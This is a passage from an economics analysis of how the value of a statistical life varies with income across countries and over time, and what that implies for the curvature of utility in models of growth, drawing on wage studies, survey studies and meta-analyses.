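Two later papers by the same two economists test whether the elasticity differs between rich and poor countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses 953 wage-based estimates from 68 studies and finds an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere. Its regression gives each article its own baseline, so the 1.1 comes from income differences within articles. Most of these articles cover a single country, so the estimate relies less on comparisons between countries than it appears to.

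Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, use 1,145 survey estimates of the value of a statistical life from 27 countries to calculate its income elasticity. The elasticity is about 1.0 in poorer countries. In richer ones it is 0.85, or 0.55 after controlling for respondents' age and for the size and type of risk in the survey.

The size of the risk reduction offered in a survey affects the estimated VSL because people adjust their answers to it too little. When the reduction is ten times as large, the VSL is about 60 percent lower, though in theory it should be the same. Masterman and Viscusi prefer an income elasticity of 0.85 for predicting VSL in another country because it includes the effects of anything else that varies with income. Including those effects is a drawback for inferring the curvature of utility, where only the effect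 of income itself is relevant.

The next table converts each estimate into curvature by subtracting 1/v, with v at 6.

| Source | Data | Income elasticity of VSL | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Surveys, wages and purchases | 1.11 (0.67 to 1.55) | 0.94 (0.50 to 1.38) |
| OECD, with controls | Surveys, wages and purchases | 1.02 (0.54 to 1.49) | 0.85 (0.37 to 1.33) |
| Viscusi and Aldy | Wages | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
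| Viscusi and Masterman | Wages, United States | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.33 to 0.53 |
| Viscusi and Masterman | Wages, other countries | 1.10 (0.81 to 1.39) | 0.94 (0.65 to 1.22) |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys, poorer countries | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys, richer countries | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.68 |

Log utility fits the OECD estimates and the wage estimates from outside the United States. A curvature of 2 lies well outside every interval in the table.

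Differences in longevity and saving between countries barely change these conversions. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, give remaining life expectancy in midlife as 45 years in the United States and 41 in India, where income is about a seventeenth of the American level. This difference adds about 0.03 to the elasticity. Consumption rises roughly in line with income across the countries they compare. Allowing for both factors changes the γ implied by the OECD's 1.11 by at most about 0.1.

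### Missing results and borrowed expectations

Wage studies have random error, so some will find by chance that dangerous jobs pay less than safe ones, which implies a negative VSL. Researchers tend not to report such results, and journals tend not to publish them. This publication bias makes published estimates of VSL too high on average.

If every result were published, precise studies should cluster around the true VSL and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. If the imprecise studies mostly report high values, the low ones have probably gone unpublished. Both papers by Viscusi and Masterman correct for this by including each estimate's standard error in the regression. In the wage data, the correction lowers the American elasticity from 0.72 to 0.52 and leaves the figure for other countries at about 1.1. In the survey data, it barely changes the average elasticity.

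A related bias probably works in the opposite direction. Viscusi and Masterman argue that researchers outside the United States treat American values as the normal range and discard results far below it. In their data, the average VSL is higher outside the United States ($15.6 million) than inside it ($13.0 million), even though average income is about 30 percent lower. Taken literally, these averages imply an elasticity of about −0.5. If researchers in poorer countries publish only values close to American ones, VSL will seem to vary less with income than it does. The standard-error correction removes some of this distortion, but it can't recover unreported results.

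### How little we know about poor countries

Studies are scarcest in the countries with the lowest incomes, where a high elasticity should be easiest to detect. Hammitt and Robinson reviewed the literature and found no VSL study from any country that the World Bank classed as low-income. Only 7 percent of the estimates in Masterman and Viscusi come from lower-middle-income countries, and none come from low-income ones. The wage data include only two countries outside the high-income group, India and Pakistan.

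A few studies can matter a lot, as those from India show. Several papers in Viscusi and Aldy's tables use the same 1990 survey of factory workers in Madras, whose average income was $778 a year. Their VSL estimates range from $1.0 million to $4.1 million depending on the statistical specification, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 times annual income. The estimate in a South Korean study was about 94 times annual income.

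Comparing India with the average study in the same dataset (a VSL of $6.7 million at an income of $26,000) gives an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.5. Comparing South Korea with that average gives 1.8. A meta-analysis with so few poor countries can therefore reach very different elasticities, depending on which of them it includes. The Indian values look implausible because they imply that someone earning $778 would give up $100 or more a year to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death.

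The OECD measures income by GDP per person because most VSL studies don't report what their participants earn. But in poor countries, the people who are easy to study, such as factory workers with formal jobs, often earn more than the average. Their VSL is then paired with an income that is too low, which biases the elasticity downwards.

### Carrying an American value abroad

Most countries have no reliable VSL studies, so governments and researchers take a figure from a richer country and adjust it for income. Economists call this benefit transfer. With a constant elasticity ε, the formula is

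VSL in country B = VSL in country A × (income in B / income in A)^ε.

Viscusi and Masterman use an American VSL of $9.6 million at an income of $55,980. A country with one-twentieth of that income would have about $2,800.

| Elasticity | Transferred VSL | Years of local income | Payment for a one-in-10,000 cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $1.85 million | 660 | $185 |
| 1 | $480,000 | 171 | $48 |
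| 1.5 | $107,000 | 38 | $10.70 |
| 2 | $24,000 | 9 | $2.40 |

At an elasticity of 1, VSL is 171 times annual income in both countries. Raising the elasticity to 2 divides the poor country's VSL by twenty.

Log utility predicts about $240,000, because the life-year ratio falls from 6 to 3 when consumption falls to a twentieth of the American level. The average elasticity over that range is 1.23, slightly above the 1.17 at American incomes. The γ = 2 function gives no usable figure, because it implies that life at that level of consumption is worse than death.

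Tables of transferred values often look like tables of measurements. Viscusi and Masterman list a VSL for each of 189 countries, from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda. They calculate these figures by scaling the US value of $9.6 million by income, assuming an elasticity of 1. Plotting the figures against income would therefore show a perfect fit and an elasticity of 1, but would not show how much people in Burundi would pay to reduce their risk of death.

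Official values are no better for this purpose. Britain's transport department used a VSL of $2.3 million in 2015, whereas the transfer formula gives $7.4 million. If income explained the whole gap between the British and American figures, the elasticity would be more than 5. The gap reflects how governments choose their figures more than how much the British value their safety.

### The earnings floor

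Hammitt and Robinson use the transfer formula to test which elasticities are plausible. They start with a US VSL of $6.3 million and an income of $1,900, the average in sub-Saharan Africa in 2007. If VSL didn't vary with income, someone there would pay $630, a third of a year's income, to cut their risk of death by one in 10,000. At an elasticity of 0.5, the payment would still be 7 percent of income. People that poor can protect themselves far more cheaply by buying food, medicine and clean water, so Hammitt and Robinson think an elasticity above 1 is more reasonable for very poor countries.

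High elasticities have the opposite problem, because they can make the transferred VSL too low. Staying alive lets a person keep earning and consuming, and most people value life for more than that. VSL should therefore be at least the discounted value of the income a person can still expect. At an elasticity of 2, the transferred VSL for India is $22,500, but an Indian in midlife could expect future income worth about $64,000. At this elasticity, VSL is below the minimum in China and every poorer country that Hammitt and Robinson examine. At 1.5, it is below the minimum only in Uganda, Ethiopia, Mozambique and Liberia. Hammitt and Robinson recommend replacing the transferred value with future income or consumption in such cases.

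In the country with one-twentieth of American income, 40 more years of income would be worth about $65,000 at a 3 percent discount rate. An elasticity of 2 gives a VSL of only $24,000. The highest constant elasticity that keeps the VSL at or above the $65,000 floor is about 1.7.

Under the consumption version of this floor, a year of life must be worth at least what a person consumes in it, so the life-year ratio v must be at least 1. Hammitt and Robinson derive this from diminishing marginal utility, but diminishing marginal utility guarantees it only if life with no consumption is no worse than death.

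The fitted functions don't satisfy that last condition when γ is 1 or more, so they violate the floor at some level of consumption. Log utility violates it only when consumption is below about $270 a year. With γ = 2, v is less than 1 when consumption is below about $11,400, which is more than a quarter of American consumption.

Evidence from middle-income countries is against the claim that poverty can make a year of life worth less than the goods consumed in it, which a defender of γ = 2 could use to reject the condition. In most of the studies from these countries that Hammitt and Robinson reviewed, VSL was 60 to 200 times annual earnings, well above the floor and not far from the American multiple of 171. In China, consumption per person in 2007 was about an eighteenth of the American level after adjusting for lower prices, and the γ = 2 function implies that life at that level is worse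 than death. Yet a review of 19 Chinese surveys between 1998 and 2019, described by the OECD, recommends VSLs from $0.4 million for transport risks to $2.8 million for health risks.

Some comparisons with middle-income countries point to higher elasticities. Hammitt and Ibarrarán estimated VSL for workers in Mexico City and found that the elasticity would be between 1.4 and 2.0 if income explained the whole difference from American estimates. Income is unlikely to explain all of it, because Mexican and American workers also differ in the jobs open to them, their access to health care and how they think about risk.

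### Travellers in Sierra Leone and water in Kenya

Few studies observe how people in poor countries trade money for safety outside factory work. *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (León and Miguel 2016) studies how travellers crossed the estuary between Sierra Leone's international airport and its capital. They could take a ferry, water taxi, hovercraft or helicopter when all four were running. The ferry cost $2 but was slow. The water taxi cost $40 and had the best safety record, with 2.6 deaths per 100,000 passenger trips. The helicopter took 12 minutes, cost the most and had a death rate of 18.4 per 100,000.

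León and Miguel interviewed 561 travellers about their current and past crossings. They inferred VSL from how people's choices varied with risk, price and time, valuing each traveller's time at their wage. The average VSL was $577,000 for Africans and $924,000 for others. The Africans earned about $29.90 an hour and the others $47.60, so VSL and wages differ by nearly the same proportion, which implies an elasticity of 1.0.

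This result is fragile. Without controls for how travellers rated the comfort, crowding and other features of each option, the two VSLs were $295,000 and $1.01 million, which implies an elasticity of 2.6. The abstract of an earlier draft, *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2013), gives the same final averages but reports an elasticity of 1.77, presumably from differences in earnings between individual travellers. With v at 6, elasticities of 1.0 and 1.77 imply a γ of 0.83 and 1.60 respectively. About a third of the travellers didn't report their earnings, so León and Miguel filled in averages for similar people.

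Both VSLs also seem too low. They equal only about nine years of the travellers' earnings, whereas someone aged 40 could expect to work for another 25 years. The VSLs of these well-paid people are therefore below the earnings floor, which suggests that they misjudged the risks. Sixty percent of them thought the ferry was the safest option, although the water taxi had a better safety record.

These travellers weren't typical of people in a poor country either. The average Sierra Leonean among them earned about 50 times the country's GDP per person, which was $1,337. If a meta-analysis used that GDP figure as the African travellers' income and compared their VSL of $577,000 with the American $9.6 million, it would get an elasticity of 0.75, even though the travellers earned more than the average American.

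People who are much poorer seem to give up far less for safety. Michael Kremer and colleagues studied how much further rural Kenyans would walk to reach cleaner water. León and Miguel report that the extra walking time implied a value of less than $1,000 for preventing one child's death from diarrhoea. If the US VSL is $6.3 million, this implies an income elasticity of more than 2.5 if the households had Kenya's average income, or more than 2.1 if they had half of it. The conversion rule would then put γ at about 2 or higher.

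The Kenyan result is the best cross-country evidence for sharp curvature, but it has other possible explanations. Families may not know how much cleaner water reduces the danger, and the person who fetches the water may not be the one who decides how the household uses its time. León and Miguel list further explanations for low spending on prevention in poor countries, including lack of cash, fatalism and a tendency to put off costs. They also list a high income elasticity, as Hall and Jones propose, but the Kenyan figure does not separate it from the others. That figure values a child's whole life at less than one year's average income, which is far below the earnings floor. It seems more likely that these parents lacked information or time than that they valued their children so little.

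### Does the elasticity fall as income rises?

The formula ε = γ + 1/v also predicts how the elasticity differs between poor and rich countries. The table gives the elasticity at four levels of consumption, with v set to 6 at the American level.

| Curvature γ | One-twentieth of US consumption | One-sixth | One-half | US level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
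| 1 (log) | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| 2 | life worse than death | 8.00 | 2.40 | 2.17 |

With γ = 2, VSL should collapse as income falls towards the level of a middle-income country, which implies an income elasticity of 8. No meta-analysis finds an elasticity close to that. Under log utility, the predicted elasticity declines gently, from 1.33 to 1.17.

The survey estimates without controls match the size of that decline well. In Masterman and Viscusi, the elasticity falls from about 1.0 to 0.85, and the break comes at an income of about $8,800, close to one-sixth of the American level. But both elasticities are roughly 0.3 lower than log utility predicts. With controls, the elasticity falls from 1.0 to 0.55, almost three times the predicted decline. The gap is larger still in the wage data, where the elasticity is 1.10 outside the United States and 0.52 inside it.

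No single utility function of this form can produce the pattern in the wage data, where the elasticity is above 1 in poorer countries and well below 1 in the United States. If γ is 0.83 or higher and v is 6 at American consumption, the elasticity is at least 1 at every income where life is better than death. If γ is lower, the elasticity is below 1 everywhere and rises with income. Matching the data would require curvature to fall as people get richer, from about 0.9 to about 0.35.

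The evidence that the elasticity falls as income rises is weaker than those averages suggest. When Viscusi and Masterman let the elasticity vary directly with income, they found no statistically significant change. Their clearest result, a drop in the elasticity from 2.6 among the lowest VSL estimates to 0.35 among the highest, comes from sorting studies by VSL rather than by income. A study can report a low VSL because of its method or by chance, even in a rich country. Masterman and Viscusi also sort their survey estimates by VSL, but when they split them by income, they again find a higher elasticity below the income cutoff.

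The OECD estimates the elasticity at 1.16 to 2.14 in low- and middle-income countries and −0.6 to 1.5 in high-income ones. The elasticity implied by log utility falls within both ranges. The range for high-income countries is wide because their incomes are too similar to estimate the elasticity precisely, and the same problem affects every estimate of how VSL changes with income near the top of the income scale. No country in these datasets is much richer than the United States, so a cross-country elasticity can't show whether the curvature of utility stays the same at several times today's American income.

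## The income elasticity of the value of life within countries and over time

Comparisons between countries show how differently rich and poor people value their lives today, but models of AI-driven growth depend on how one society's valuation of life changes as it gets richer. Measuring VSL in the same country at several dates comes closer to capturing that change, because it removes the effect of lasting differences between countries in culture, law and job markets. The ideal data would follow the same people for decades and record what they pay for safety, but the OECD notes that no such data are available. Researchers have to compare different samples from the same population, and only a handful have done so.

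### American wages, 1940 to 1980

*Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003) is one of the two wage studies that Hall and Jones cited. Costa and Kahn combined census data on the pay of full-time male workers aged 18 to 45 with official figures for deaths per million hours worked in 110 industries. For each census from 1940 to 1980, they estimated how much more men earned in dangerous industries than similar men did in safer ones.

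In one of their regressions for 1980, each additional death per million hours worked was associated with $5.66 more in hourly pay, in 1990 dollars. Over a million hours, that comes to $5.66 million per additional death, which is the VSL. Some of the extra pay compensates for injuries rather than deaths, and controlling for injuries lowers the figure to $4.2 million. Injury records for the earlier years weren't comparable, so the main estimates leave injuries out.

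VSL rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980. Its elasticity with respect to national income per person was 1.5 (confidence interval 0.9 to 2.1) or 1.7 (1.3 to 2.1), depending on the form of the wage equation, and about 2.0 after controlling for the average risk that workers faced. Each estimate comes from a line through only five points. When Costa and Kahn used wages instead of national income, the elasticities were similar but the intervals ran from roughly zero to 3.

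Converting these elasticities to curvature at a life-year ratio of 6 would overstate γ, because Americans were poorer then and the ratio would have been lower. In 1960 they consumed about a third of what they do today. If the ratio is 6 today, log utility predicts an elasticity of 1.2 at 1960 consumption, and γ = 2 predicts 2.75. An elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 therefore implies a γ of about 1.2 to 1.4, and an elasticity of 2.0 implies about 1.6. Taken at face value, the American wage data suggest more curvature than log utility but less than Hall and Jones prefer.

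Workplace deaths fell steeply over these forty years, but the extra pay for the remaining danger rose. Costa and Kahn infer that workers' demand for safety had grown, because cheaper accident prevention alone should have lowered that extra pay. They regard their trend as a lower bound, partly because employers paid a growing share of compensation as benefits, which wage data omit.

Their forecast for later years looks a little high. They predicted a VSL of $8.5 million to $12.1 million for 2000, in 2002 dollars, whereas Viscusi and Aldy preferred $7 million. But half of all American studies put VSL between $5 million and $12 million, so this comparison is a weak test of the forecast.

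### Taiwan's fivefold rise

The other wage study that Hall and Jones cited, a 2000 draft called *Survival is a Luxury Good*, found that VSL in Taiwan had grown two to three times as fast as income per person. The published version, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022), reaches the opposite conclusion.

The data cover more than 10,000 full-time workers in each year from 1982 to 1997, along with death rates for 26 industries. In 1982, one extra death per 10,000 workers was associated with 1.6 percent higher wages. By 1997 the premium was 4.3 percent, and real hourly wages had more than doubled. Because both the premium and wages rose, VSL increased about fivefold, from $0.9 million to $4.8 million (in 1991 dollars). The death rate roughly halved over the same period.

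The elasticity this implies depends on the measure of income. GDP per person grew about 2.7-fold, while real household earnings grew by about 60 percent. Earnings grew less partly because fewer members of each household worked.

| Measure of income | Elasticity of average VSL | Controlling for average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings | 4.0 to 4.8 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| GDP per person | 2.4 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 1.7 |

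Hammitt and colleagues emphasise the top row, which gives their headline range of two to five. The bottom row better matches a growth model that tracks consumption per person. None of its estimates that control for risk differs significantly from one, even before any correction for how workers choose jobs.

### How the correction works

Among the jobs open to a worker, the more dangerous ones pay more. The worker picks the job at which the extra pay for a little more danger just makes up for that danger, so the rate at which pay rises with risk at that job reveals their VSL. In Taiwan, pay came to rise more steeply with risk, and workers moved to safer jobs. The average rate therefore reflects what employers were offering as well as what workers wanted. Hammitt and colleagues take four steps to separate the two.

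1. They estimate the menu for each of the sixteen years by regressing the logarithm of wages on industry death rates and workers' characteristics.
2. They use each worker's sex, age, education, household size and household income to predict how dangerous a job that person would choose.
3. They find the slope of that year's menu at the predicted job, which gives a predicted VSL for each worker.
4. They pool all 185,000 observations and regress the logarithm of predicted VSL on the logarithm of household income, holding predicted risk, age, education and household size constant. The coefficient on income is the income elasticity of VSL.

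The last step is complicated because a worker's risk and VSL both result from the same choice of job, so an ordinary regression can't show which affects the other. Hammitt and colleagues therefore use only the part of risk that they can predict from other characteristics, such as sex and marital status. This gives elasticities of 0.75 to 0.91, and workers in more danger have a higher VSL, as theory predicts. An ordinary regression gives elasticities of 0.65 to 0.73, but finds a lower VSL for workers in more danger. At a life-year ratio of 6, the full range of 0.65 to 0.91 implies a γ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

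The correction addresses a real problem, but the fourth step probably no longer measures growth over time. Judging by the means and standard deviations in the paper, roughly nine-tenths of the variation in household income was between households in the same year, so the pooled estimate mostly reflects differences between richer and poorer workers.

The method also almost rules out a high elasticity within a single year. The menu has the same percentage premium for risk for everyone, so a worker's predicted VSL is proportional to their predicted wage. Household income also includes other people's earnings (the average worker earned between 33 and 44 percent of the total), and a worker's wage tends to rise less than proportionally with household income.

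Suppose the elasticity were 4 over time and 0.5 between workers in the same year. If we ignore the other controls and weight the two elasticities by their shares of the variation in income, the pooled estimate would be about 0.85. That is within the corrected range, even though VSL in this example grows four times as fast as income over time. The reported standard error of about 0.005 doesn't reflect this problem, because it is calculated as if the 185,000 workers were independent observations, when they share only sixteen menus.

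Hall and Jones can no longer count the Taiwanese data as support, because Hammitt and colleagues now attribute their original result to bias. They say the American result has the same weakness, though they don't re-estimate it. But the corrected Taiwanese figure is only weak evidence that VSL grows more slowly than income as a country develops.

### Asking the same questions again

Surveys avoid the problem of job choice, because the researcher decides which risks people consider. *Valuing Mortality Risk in China* (Hammitt, Geng and colleagues, 2019) compares surveys of 671 adults in Chengdu in 2005 and 1,051 in 2016. Interviewers described a painless treatment that would cut the risk of dying in the next year by 3 or 5 in 10,000, and asked people whether they would buy it at various prices.

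The median value of the larger cut in the risk of death rose from about 60 yuan to about 1,600, while median income rose from about 10,000 yuan a year to 36,000. Estimated VSL rose 25-fold, from $22,000 to $550,000. If income explains the whole change, the elasticity is about 2.5 according to the working paper and 3 according to the OECD.

An increase this large probably has other causes. At Chengdu's income levels, log utility predicts that VSL should have risen about fivefold. The γ = 2 function again gives no usable figure at such low incomes. The 2005 VSL also looks too low, because it was 15 times median income, below the earnings floor of about 23 times. By 2016 the multiple was 107, which is normal for a middle-income country.

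In the 2005 survey, 72 percent of people put a positive value on the treatment. In the 2016 survey, only 52 percent did, and the rest turned it down even when it was free. Some of the change in VSL may therefore reflect how people understood the questions or whether they trusted the offer.

Alberini and Ščasný (2021) found a much smaller change in VSL between two samples of Czechs who answered the same questionnaire about cancer risk five years apart. Differences in income and in how much people dreaded cancer explained the whole change. They report an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, while the OECD cites about 0.77 from the same study. Incomes change little in five years, so the estimate probably relies mainly on differences between respondents.

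### Richer and poorer people in the same country

In a 2010 study that Hammitt and Robinson summarise, Thomas Kniesner, Kip Viscusi and James Ziliak used quantile regression to estimate the extra pay American workers receive for risk at different points in the wage distribution, instead of only on average. The income elasticity of VSL was 2.24 at the 10th percentile of wages and 1.23 at the 90th, with a mean of 1.44. An elasticity above one means that better-paid workers receive a larger percentage premium for the same risk.

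These estimates are far above the 0.5 to 0.7 that Viscusi and Masterman found for the United States by pooling studies. A meta-analysis typically has one average income for each study, and those averages vary little among American studies, so differences in method can obscure the effect of income. Errors in measuring income also bias the estimated elasticity towards zero. Kniesner and his colleagues instead used a single dataset with a wide range of wages, in which the 10th percentile was about $20,300 a year.

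Hammitt and Robinson suggest that averaging obscures high elasticities among poorer workers. This can only be part of the explanation, because even the best-paid workers had an elasticity about twice the meta-analysis estimate. The decline from 2.24 for low-paid workers to 1.23 for high-paid workers is also too steep for any of the fitted utility functions. The first figure is close to what γ = 2 predicts, and the second is close to what log utility predicts.

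Surveys that compare respondents with different incomes give the lowest elasticities, mostly 0.1 to 0.4 in high-income countries. One Chinese survey found 0.06 to 0.2, but another found 1.4. An elasticity of 0.1 would imply a slightly negative γ, so an extra dollar would be worth more to a rich person than to a poor one. That is implausible, so these surveys must be missing most of the effect of income, possibly because they record a single year's income rather than lifetime income.

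| Evidence | Main comparison | Income elasticity of VSL |
|---|---|---|
| American wages, 1940–1980 | Between dates | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Taiwanese wages, uncorrected | Between dates | 1.3 to 4.8 |
| Chengdu surveys | Between dates | 2.5 to 3 |
| Taiwanese wages, corrected | Between workers | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| American wages by level of pay | Between workers | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Czech surveys | Between respondents | 0.5 to 0.8 |
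| Surveys in high-income countries | Between respondents | 0.1 to 0.4 |

Elasticities estimated by comparing dates are all above one, while those estimated by comparing people are mostly below one. If only income differed, the two should match. Survey error explains some of the gap, and so do the many other things that change as a country gets richer.

### What else changes over time

People may come to fear death more for reasons unrelated to income. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* gives the example of people who stop believing in heaven. People may also learn more about the dangers they face. If coal miners once thought mining was safer than it was, they would have demanded more extra pay as they learned the truth, even if they valued their lives no more than before. Longer lives also raise the VSL, but add only about 0.1 to the American elasticity.

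The mix of jobs matters more in Taiwan than in the United States. Costa and Kahn attribute at least 82 percent of the fall in American workplace deaths to industries becoming safer, rather than to workers moving between them. In Taiwan, new industries such as microelectronics offered better careers as well as safer work, so steelmakers may have had to raise wages to keep their workers. That increase would appear in a wage regression as compensation for danger. The average age of Taiwanese workers in the data also rose by five years and their average schooling by two, which could have raised VSL.

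In the OECD's collection of studies, VSL estimates at a given GDP per person fall by roughly $0.10 million to $0.16 million with each later year of data. People may have become less willing to pay for safety at a given income, or newer methods may produce lower estimates. Either way, a simple comparison of old and new estimates would understate the effect of income.

New products are harder to classify, because they can push VSL up or down. Trammell therefore doubts Hall and Jones's assumption that growth must always make people more concerned with safety. A forecast of VSL should include the effect of new products, since future growth will bring more of them. But an elasticity that includes this effect doesn't measure the curvature of a fixed utility function.

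### American VSL since 1980

Trammell and Jones extend the American series to 2024 by adding the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $13.7 million to the Costa and Kahn estimates. The growth rates below are adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Yearly growth in VSL |
|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 5.2% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 8.8% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.1% |
| 1980–2024 | 0.4% |
| 1940–2024 | 2.2% |

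Consumption per person grew by about 2 percent a year from 1940 to 2024, so the elasticity over that period is about 1.1, close to what log utility predicts. But the elasticity is well above one before 1980 and well below one afterwards.

The apparent slowdown may be an artefact of joining two sources. The estimates up to 1980 come from the wages of young men, whereas the 2024 figure is an official value for everyone. Trammell warns that little can be learned from extending the series this way, because different methods produce such different VSLs. Even within the earlier estimates, VSL grew eight times as fast in the 1960s as in the 1950s, although income growth changed far less.

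### The elasticities that US agencies use

Government agencies need an income elasticity to update old VSL estimates and to value lives that a policy will save decades from now. Hammitt and Robinson report that in 2011 the EPA used a central value of 0.40, the Department of Homeland Security 0.47 and the Department of Transportation 0.55. The EPA's figure came from a 1999 review that relied mainly on surveys comparing respondents with different incomes, which give the lowest elasticities. The other two came from Viscusi and Aldy's meta-analysis. The Department of Transportation has since moved to 1.0, so its VSL now rises in proportion to real earnings.

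The choice of elasticity matters most for policies with distant benefits, such as rules on storing radioactive waste. If income per person grows by 1.4 percent a year, it doubles in fifty years. Over that time, VSL rises by 32 percent with an elasticity of 0.4, doubles with an elasticity of 1, and nearly triples with an elasticity of 1.5.

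## Why VSL evidence and other measures of curvature disagree

Most estimates of how VSL varies with income imply that γ is below one, but people's aversion to financial risk seems to imply a much higher value. In the published version of *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, Kaplow (2005) points out that estimates of relative risk aversion, the usual measure of how much people dislike gambling with their income, are often well above one. In the standard utility function, relative risk aversion equals γ, so the income elasticity of VSL, ε = γ + 1/v, should be higher still. Yet the estimates of that elasticity available to Kaplow were only 0.5 to 0.6.

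Kaplow adds that such low elasticities are hard to reconcile even with risk aversion below one, because they would require life with no consumption to be better than death. Newer cross-country estimates of the elasticity, at about 1.1, reduce the conflict but do not remove it. Lashkari uses elasticities of 0.5 to 1 and puts γ between 0.3 and 0.8, less than half the value of 2 that Hall and Jones prefer.

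### One number for three kinds of behaviour

Hall and Jones point out that several branches of economics use the same utility function for different purposes. In finance, γ measures aversion to gambles, while in macroeconomics it measures reluctance to shift consumption from one year to another. Once an intercept is added to the function, γ also governs how fast the value of life rises with income.

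| Behaviour | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure consumption that is as good as an even chance of $20,000 or $80,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Extra yearly growth in consumption when the interest rate rises by 1 percentage point | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Rise in the value of a life-year when consumption rises by 10% (v = 6) | 12% | 23% |

One number may not fit all three rows. For example, someone might hate gambles but not mind spending a lot one year and little the next. Models that weigh growth against the risk of death depend mostly on the last row, but most of the research economists cite for γ concerns the other two.

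### What saving, investing and work imply

Economists who study saving estimate the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, or 1/γ, from how consumption responds to interest rates. In *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988), Hall found no strong evidence in twentieth-century American data that this elasticity was above zero. An elasticity near zero would imply a very large γ. Estimates now range from near 0 to about 2. In *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (2020), Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues treat values below one, which imply a γ above one, as the relevant case for most research. But people who can't borrow, or who ignore interest rates, will respond weakly whatever their utility function.

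Financial market data suggest even higher values of γ. Stocks have earned far more than safe bonds over long periods, yet many people own few or none. Explaining this by curvature alone requires a very high γ, and many estimates of risk aversion are above 5. But if γ were 5 and v were 6, life would be no better than death at a consumption of about $18,000 a year, nearly half the American average. That is hard to believe, so something other than curvature probably makes investors so cautious.

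Labor supply evidence points to lower values of γ. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty 2006) infers γ from how people respond to higher wages. If the wage of a worker with no other income rises by 1 percent, each hour of work buys 1 percent more, but the worker is also 1 percent richer, so each extra purchase adds γ percent less utility. The utility gained from an hour's work changes by 1 − γ percent. If γ is 2, it falls by 1 percent, and the worker should cut their hours. Studies don't find that higher wages reduce work sharply, so γ can't be very large.

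Chetty adjusts this argument for two complications. First, a 1 percent wage rise increases total income by less than 1 percent for people who also have income from savings, so they can have a γ somewhat above one and still not cut their hours. For the United States as a whole, where capital income is about half of labour income, γ can be as high as 1.5 before hours fall. Second, people may get more out of consumption when they are working, which would keep them at work even if γ were high. Chetty uses studies of job loss, disability and retirement to limit the size of this effect, and concludes that it would lower consumption by less than 15 percent when someone stops work altogether.

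Across 33 sets of estimates, the average γ is 0.71 if the enjoyment of consumption doesn't depend on work, and 0.97 at Chetty's upper limit for that dependence. A γ above 2 would require higher wages to reduce work by more than any of the studies found. Hall and Jones counted labour supply among their reasons for choosing 2, but on Chetty's evidence 2 is the upper limit and log utility (γ = 1) is the best estimate, which is close to the 0.94 implied by VSL across countries. The VSL evidence conflicts mainly with evidence from saving and financial markets.

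### Flexible hours and fixed bills

People who become richer can work less instead of consuming more. Evans and Smith (2010), in *Measuring How Risk Tradeoffs Adjust With Income*, build a model in which people change how much they work after an income shock, such as an unexpected medical bill. This change affects both their risk aversion and the income elasticity of their VSL, and accounting for it reconciles some of the inconsistencies between theory and estimates.

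A simple version shows the mechanism. Suppose people consume a fraction m of any windfall and use the rest to work less. A windfall worth 1 percent of consumption then raises consumption by only m percent. If the enjoyment of consumption doesn't depend on hours worked, marginal utility falls by γm percent, and

ε = γm + 1/v.

With γ at 2, v at 6 and m at 0.8, the elasticity is 1.77 instead of 2.17. It would fall to 1.1 only if people used more than half of every windfall to work less, which seems far too much.

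This formula compares VSL with the windfall. Many studies instead record people's actual income, which rises by less than the windfall if they cut their hours. Relative to actual income, the elasticity is γ + 1/(vm), slightly higher than in the standard formula, so a low estimate still implies a low γ. Aldy and Smyth, in *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life*, reconcile widely varying elasticities by using several measures of income and letting people in their model choose their leisure.

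The elasticity can fall below γ if working makes money more useful and richer people work longer hours. But if γ is 2 and longer hours account for half of the income difference between two workers, Chetty's upper limit on how much working makes money more useful would reduce the γ term only to 1.85.

Evans and Smith also consider commitments such as mortgages, which restrict how people can respond to a shock. They use a survey of older Americans to examine whether people leave work when a spouse falls ill and whether a mortgage constrains that choice.

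Commitments may explain much of Kaplow's puzzle. Suppose half of a family's spending goes on a house that it can't quickly leave. If its income falls by 1 percent, the family has to cut its other spending by 2 percent. With a γ of 1, marginal utility rises by 2 percent, so the family is as wary of a small gamble as if γ were 2. After a few years it can move somewhere cheaper, and its behaviour again reflects a γ of 1. Chetty similarly argues that diminishing marginal utility can't be the main source of the high risk aversion in financial choices, and cites commitments as one alternative explanation.

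This explanation doesn't justify using γ = 2 for VSL. VSL comparisons across countries or generations involve people who have long since adjusted their housing and other commitments to their incomes, so the relevant value is the long-run γ of 1.

### Separating gambles from saving

A more radical solution is to replace the single γ with two parameters. Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which are common in finance, have one parameter for reluctance to shift consumption over time (σ here) and another for aversion to gambles (α). The standard model is the case where σ = α.

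Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, apply these preferences to VSL. In their basic form, and leaving aside risks other than death, lifetime utility V is

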